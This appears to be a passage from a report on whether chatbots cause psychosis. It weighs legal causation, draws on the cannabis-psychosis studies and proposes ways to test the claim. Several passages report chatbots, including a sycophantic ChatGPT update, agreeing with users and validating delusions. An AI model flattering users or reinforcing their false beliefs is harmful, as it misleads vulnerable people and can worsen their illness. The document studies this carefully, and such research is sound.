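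An expert on specific causation has a further problem, because a civil plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. If heavy use raised the number of first episodes from 300 to 450, general causation would be established, but the chatbot would have caused only one case in three. To say that it probably caused Anna's episode, an expert would need evidence from her own history, such as dated messages in which the belief first appears after the chatbot suggested it. Without that, even a judge who accepted the general science could see the opinion as speculation.

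Claims about dependency seem safer. Researchers have randomly assigned people to warmer or colder chatbots, and to periods without AI, much like the experiments on giving up social media that Twenge cited. OpenAI would stress that the effects were small on average, but an expert could describe them without going beyond the evidence. The same is true of an amplification claim if there is a full transcript and the illness is well documented.

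Some of the plaintiffs' best evidence needs no scientific theory. Jurors can read what ChatGPT wrote to Brooks. Experts probably could not tell them what OpenAI knew or intended, since Kuhl excluded such opinions from Goldfield and Bagot. Former employees could describe what they saw, as she allowed Bejar to do. OpenAI has also said publicly that it had no specific test for sycophancy before it released the April 2025 update, which bears on whether the company was careless. The plaintiffs will still need experts to connect any carelessness to an illness.

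## Cannabis and psychosis: how a causal claim of this kind is tested

In the ChatGPT lawsuits, experts may have to argue from case reports and chat logs that a popular product can trigger a rare illness. Researchers have studied a similar claim about cannabis since 1987, with far better data. Most people who use cannabis never become psychotic, but doctors have long suspected that it triggers psychosis in a vulnerable minority. The comparison is useful only for showing how to test such a claim. Cannabis acts directly on the brain, so proof that it causes psychosis would not make the claim about chatbots more likely.

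### The Swedish conscripts

In 1969 and 1970 the Swedish army questioned almost every man in the country aged 18 to 20 about drug use and many other things. Researchers later used hospital records to identify those who had developed schizophrenia. A review, *Gone to Pot*, credits this study with first drawing attention to the link between cannabis and psychosis. *Legalized Cannabis in Colorado Emergency Departments* reports that, among 45,570 conscripts, those who had tried cannabis by 18 were 2.4 times as likely as the rest to be diagnosed with schizophrenia over the next 15 years.

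A 27-year follow-up covered 50,087 men from the same survey, of whom 362 developed schizophrenia. The odds ratios compare each group with men who had used no drugs.

| Times used cannabis | Men who developed schizophrenia | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 215 of 36,429 (0.6%) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Once | 2 of 608 (0.3%) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 to 4 | 8 of 1,380 (0.6%) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
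| 5 to 10 | 9 of 806 (1.1%) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 11 to 50 | 13 of 689 (1.9%) | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| More than 50 | 28 of 731 (3.8%) | 6.7 | 3.1 |

Men who had used cannabis a few times had no extra risk, but beyond that the risk rose with use. Adjusting for other differences between the men, such as earlier psychiatric diagnoses, IQ, smoking and growing up in a city, cut the figure for the heaviest users by more than half, so those differences explain much of the raw gap. Even among the heaviest users, 96% did not develop schizophrenia. Pointing to heavy users who are well is therefore a poor argument against a causal link, for chatbots as well as cannabis.

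### Later studies in Europe and North America

*The contribution of cannabis use* (Di Forti, Quattrone and colleagues, 2019) compared 901 patients in a first episode of psychosis with 1,237 other people from the same 11 areas of Europe and Brazil. Almost 30% of the patients had used cannabis daily at some time, compared with 7% of the others. After adjustment for education, employment, tobacco and other drugs, the odds of psychosis were 3.2 times as high for daily users as for people who had never used cannabis, and 4.8 times as high for daily users of high-potency cannabis. The researchers did not mention cannabis in their recruitment material, so that people with strong views on it would not be more eager than others to take part.

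They also estimated that 30% of first episodes of psychosis in London and 50% in Amsterdam would not happen if high-potency cannabis were no longer available. The calculation assumes that cannabis causes psychosis, so these figures are not evidence that it does. The study's main weakness is that patients described their cannabis use after they had fallen ill.

Young-Wolff, Cortez and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent Cannabis Use and Risk of Psychotic, Bipolar, Depressive, and Anxiety Disorders*, avoided that problem. They studied 463,396 Californians aged 13 to 17 who answered a confidential questionnaire at routine check-ups. Those who reported using cannabis in the past year were later diagnosed with psychotic disorders at 2.19 times the rate of the others. When the researchers excluded everyone with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, the figure was still 1.99. But the teenagers could answer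 only yes or no, so the study grouped those who had tried one joint with those who smoked every day.

Myran, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in Incident Schizophrenia Diagnoses Associated With Cannabis Use Disorder*, used the health records of 13.6 million people in Ontario to study what happened when cannabis became easier to get. Recreational cannabis became legal there in 2018. The share of new schizophrenia cases that they attributed to severe cannabis problems rose from 3.7% before the changes in policy to 10.3% after legalisation, but the overall rate of new cases hardly changed, going from 53.5 to 53.3 per 100,000 people a year.

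Myran and colleagues suggest several reasons. Doctors may have become reluctant to diagnose schizophrenia in people who use drugs, which would fit the 60% rise in diagnoses of unspecified psychosis. Hospitals may have got better at recording cannabis problems, or the true effect of cannabis may be small. The same puzzle could easily arise as more people use chatbots.

### How far researchers have answered the objections

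People in the early stages of psychosis may use cannabis to calm themselves, which would be reverse causation. If that explained the whole link between cannabis and psychosis, the link should fade among men who fell ill long after the army questioned them. For conscripts diagnosed more than five years after that questioning, the adjusted odds ratio for having ever used cannabis was only 1.2, which could be chance, but for the heaviest users it was still 2.5. The conscript study is therefore fairly good evidence against reverse causation in heavy users, but poor evidence against it in light users.

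Genes offer another way to test the direction of causation, because an illness can't change the genes a person was born with. *Cannabis use and risk of schizophrenia* used ten genetic variants that make people slightly more likely to try cannabis, and found that they were also associated with a slightly higher risk of schizophrenia. The variants explained only 1% of the variation in cannabis use, so the test is imprecise. Underwood and Hall (2026), in *Cannabis and Psychosis*, report that newer genetic studies find causation in both directions, and that one of these studies found it running mainly from problem cannabis use to schizophrenia. The illness can apparently lead to cannabis use, as sceptics say, but the reverse also appears to be true.

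Cannabis users also tend to smoke tobacco and take other drugs. Conscripts who had used only cannabis still had 1.9 times the odds of schizophrenia, though that figure rests on 18 cases. Tobacco is harder to rule out as an explanation. *Cannabis and tobacco co-use predicts psychosis in clinical high risk cohorts* followed 734 people at high risk and found that more frequent cannabis use predicted psychosis (hazard ratio 1.17), while tobacco use was not a significant predictor (1.12). These estimates are too close and too uncertain to show whether cannabis matters more than tobacco.

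The most difficult objection is that the same genes may dispose people both to use cannabis and to become psychotic. *Investigating the polygenic relationship between heavy cannabis use and schizophrenia* notes that both are partly heritable. In *The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use*, Austin-Zimmerman, Spinazzola and colleagues (2024) scored some of Di Forti's participants for genetic risk of schizophrenia. Adjusting for the score made little difference, and daily users of high-potency cannabis still had about five times the odds of psychosis. But such scores measure only part of a person's inherited risk.

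Siblings share their upbringing and about half their genes, so comparing them removes much of the confounding from family background. *Association Between Cannabis Use and Psychosis-Related Outcomes Using Sibling Pair Analysis* found that the link between earlier cannabis use and delusion-like beliefs remained when siblings were compared with each other. This result concerns questionnaire scores, not illness. Sibling comparisons can also weaken a causal claim. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, children whose mothers smoked in pregnancy have more attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but eight studies also found raised levels in their unexposed siblings, which suggests that the cause is something in the family rather than the smoking.

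Together, these studies make a strong case that heavy cannabis use causes some psychosis. But almost forty years after the first conscript study, the Danish epidemiologist Hjorthøj (2025) still used the word "if" when describing the association as causal in *Cannabis and psychosis*.

### Why Bradford Hill's considerations are not a checklist

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. They include timing, dose, consistency, experiment and plausibility. *Does Cannabis Use Contribute to Schizophrenia?* applies his list to cannabis. It reports a pooled odds ratio of 2.88 from ten studies and concludes that cannabis probably contributes to schizophrenia.

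Hill didn't think any number of his items proved a cause, and each can mislead. Dose is a good example. The conscripts' risk of schizophrenia rose with cannabis use, as it should if cannabis causes the illness. But risk would also rise with use if early symptoms drove men to cannabis, because the men with the worst symptoms would smoke the most.

Consistency across studies has a similar weakness. *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use* describes cohorts in the Netherlands, Germany and New Zealand in which regular users had two to three times the risk. But if genes that contribute to both cannabis use and psychosis distort one of these studies, they probably distort them all. Agreement is more convincing when the studies have different flaws, such as a cohort, a sibling comparison and a genetic analysis.

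Cannabis has been tested in unusually direct experiments. Researchers have injected volunteers with THC, the main psychoactive ingredient, and seen an increase in psychotic experiences, as Young-Wolff and colleagues note. This is excellent evidence that the drug can cause short-lived symptoms, but not that it can cause a lasting illness. There is also a plausible mechanism, because THC acts on receptors that affect the brain's control of dopamine, though people can usually think of a plausible mechanism once they believe in a link.

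Timing is the only necessary criterion, because a cause must come before its effect. Meeting it proves little, since many other things also happened before the patient became ill.

### The same considerations applied to chatbots

Chat logs can show to the minute when a belief appeared, which is better evidence of timing than cannabis researchers usually have. But researchers lack a large group of people whose chatbot use and mental health were recorded while they were still well. Buck and Maheux's survey measured both at the same time, and the hospital studies began with people who were already patients.

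The main evidence on dose is the link between risk and frequent use in that same survey, which has the same weakness. Researchers also need to decide what counts as a dose. For cannabis, potency matters as well as frequency, and the nearest equivalent to potency is probably how readily a chatbot agrees with its user. If agreement causes the harm, people who spend three hours a night with a sycophantic model should fare worse than people who spend as long with a blunt one. If both groups fare equally badly, lost sleep or isolation would be a better explanation.

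The case reports from Denmark, California and Tennessee look consistent, but selection bias is a large flaw in all of them. No study has yet compared rates of illness between heavy chatbot users and otherwise similar people.

Experiments have shown that sycophantic replies make people more certain that they were right in a quarrel, and that a month of using a warm chatbot makes them somewhat more inclined to think AI is conscious. These results are weaker than those from the THC injections, because the chatbot researchers did not report that anyone developed psychotic symptoms. But they show that a chatbot's manner can shift beliefs in the expected direction.

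Plausibility is the strongest item in the case that chatbots destabilise users, but the brainwashing dispute is a good reason not to rely on it. Singer's account of how a group wears down a doubter was as easy to follow as the idea that a chatbot's constant agreement could strengthen a delusion.

### Studies that would supply what is missing

The quickest useful study would copy the design used by Di Forti and colleagues. Researchers would ask new patients and their healthy neighbours about many habits, placing chatbots in the middle of the list and leaving them out of the advertisements. Participants could then share their usage records, so the study wouldn't have to rely on memory.

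A cohort study would be slower but better. Researchers would record people's chatbot use, sleep, drug use and early symptoms, then wait to see who fell ill. Suppose 500,000 people join and 1% are very heavy users. At the pooled rate of 26.6 new cases per 100,000 a year, those 5,000 heavy users would have about 7 first episodes in five years if chatbots were harmless, and about 13 if chatbots doubled the risk. Chance could obscure a difference that small. In the Californian cohort, there were about 2.4 diagnoses per 1,000 people a year (the paper prints a tenth of this, apparently by mistake). At that rate, the expected numbers would be about 60 and 120. Researchers should therefore recruit teenagers and young adults.

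Studies of chatbot use could also compare siblings. *The association between cannabis abuse and subsequent schizophrenia* (Giordano, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2015) used Swedish national registers to compare relatives, and researchers in a country with similar registers could do the same for chatbots if people agreed to share their usage data.

Psychiatrists at UCSF and Stanford University plan to link patients' chat logs to their psychiatric history and treatment records. According to López González, Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. The study could show whether symptoms in the medical record came before the long conversations, and whether patients got worse after particular kinds of reply. Since it covers people who are already mentally ill, it is better suited to studying amplification than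 induction. The researchers will also need logs from people who stayed well, because otherwise the markers they find may indicate heavy use rather than a coming crisis.

Researchers studying psychosis linked to chatbot use should follow patients for years, because an episode that seems to be caused by a drug or a chatbot can be the start of a longer illness. *Cannabis, psychosis, and violence* cites a pooled analysis in which 34% of people with cannabis-induced psychosis later developed schizophrenia.

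Changes to the models offer a natural experiment. The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a poor candidate because it lasted less than a week, but companies also make permanent changes. Simply comparing illness before and after such a change would have the same problems as the Ontario study, where habits had begun to change before the law did and the pandemic disrupted health care afterwards. Releasing a new version to a random half of users first would be a much better test.

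Suppose a company did this for three months among the heaviest 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users. Each half would contain six million people and have about 400 first episodes of psychosis anyway. If one version raised the risk by a fifth, its half would have about 480, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Finding the cases would be the hard part, because OpenAI doesn't have its users' medical records and many people wait years for treatment. A company also shouldn't keep people on a version it believes is more dangerous. But OpenAI tried the April 2025 update on a small group before releasing it, so it could at least have compared signs of delusion in that group with signs in other users.

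Finally, health services could monitor chatbots roughly as they monitor medicines. Doctors would report suspected harm on a standard form, giving the product, the version and the dates. The reports would only raise suspicions, as the Human Line Project's did, but health services could use a central register to see whether one model attracted far more reports than its share of users would predict. This would work only if doctors asked patients about their chatbot use. Stephan Taylor, who chairs psychiatry at the University of Michigan, had not treated a patient with psychosis triggered by a chatbot, but he has started asking his psychosis patients about chatbots.

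### How much evidence each claim needs

People who argue about "AI psychosis" are often arguing about different claims, some of which are much easier to establish than others.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots validate delusions | Logs or controlled tests in which chatbots agree with delusional statements, checked by people. To say how often, a random sample of conversations | A user's memory of what the chatbot wrote |
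| They worsen existing delusions | Patients with similar symptoms at the start, some of whom then use chatbots more, or use more agreeable ones, and deteriorate further | One patient who got worse while a chatbot agreed |
| They cause new psychosis | More first episodes among people who used chatbots heavily while well than among similar people who didn't, in at least two studies with different weaknesses | A count of cases without the number to expect by chance |
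| They create dependency | Users who want to cut down, repeatedly fail and lose something as a result, plus a trial in which a chatbot's design changes how often this happens | Long hours, or sadness when the chatbot is gone |
| A chatbot caused this person's illness | Good evidence that such a chatbot can cause such an illness, plus a dated history that makes other causes less likely in this case | Either of these without the other |

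The last claim is one of specific causation, which depends partly on how much the exposure raises the risk in general. If an exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without it is

(*R* − 1) / *R*

Myran and colleagues use this expression in their own calculation. For the conscripts who had ever used cannabis, *R* was 1.5 after adjustment, so cannabis would account for a third of their cases even if the link were entirely causal. For Di Forti's daily users, *R* was about 3.2 and the share would be 69%. A doctor could reasonably tell a daily user that cannabis probably caused his psychosis, but not a man who had tried it twice. Nobody knows *R* for chatbots at any dose, so for now an opinion about one patient has to rest almost entirely on that patient's history.

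### Acting before the proof is complete

Health officials acted on cannabis before researchers were certain that it causes psychosis, and researchers still qualify the claim. If chatbots do cause psychosis, waiting for certainty would leave many people ill unnecessarily. But false alarms also do harm. In the brainwashing dispute, they led parents to pay for the abduction of their adult children. A false alarm about chatbots could lead a family to take away a young woman's phone and delay her treatment for schizophrenia, or scare a lonely man away from something that was helping him.

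The proof required for a causal claim should depend on how the claim will be used. Suppose there is a 10% chance that flattery doubles the risk of psychosis for ChatGPT's heaviest users. If it does, it causes about 3,200 extra cases a year, so making the chatbot less flattering would prevent an expected 320 cases a year. That would easily justify such an inexpensive change, provided users don't move to a more flattering product. But a 10% chance is far too low to justify telling a jury that ChatGPT made someone ill.

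Asking every new patient about chatbot use takes a minute, so a suspicion of harm is enough to justify it. Warning people who have had a manic or psychotic episode requires little more evidence than that. Banning adults from long chatbot conversations would take away something many of them value, so it should require evidence nearly as strong as that linking cannabis to psychosis.

The APA seems to have adopted a similar view. In a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) republished in August, Vaile Wright, a senior director at the APA, said that "we just don't have the empirical evidence" to understand what was happening. The association's board had said much the same about coercive persuasion in 1987. In June 2026 the APA nevertheless issued a guide for people who ask AI for advice about their mental health. It recommends checking a chatbot's answers with a health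 professional, asking the chatbot to challenge one's thinking, and limiting use so that it doesn't interfere with sleep, work or social life. It doesn't tell people to stop, which would be unrealistic given that, according to Scientific American, as many as 77% of American psychologists say their patients use AI.

The advice about sleep is sound even if chatbots are harmless, because losing sleep can by itself contribute to psychosis. Asking a chatbot for opposing views is less likely to help the people at greatest risk, since someone who is certain of a delusion has little reason to want it challenged. Protecting them depends more on how companies design the product. APA's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026), published in the association's magazine in September, describes psychologists as "pushing for safeguards to protect vulnerable users". It also refers to "AI-induced psychological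 harm". That wording is fair for some kinds of distress, but the evidence does not establish that AI induces psychosis.
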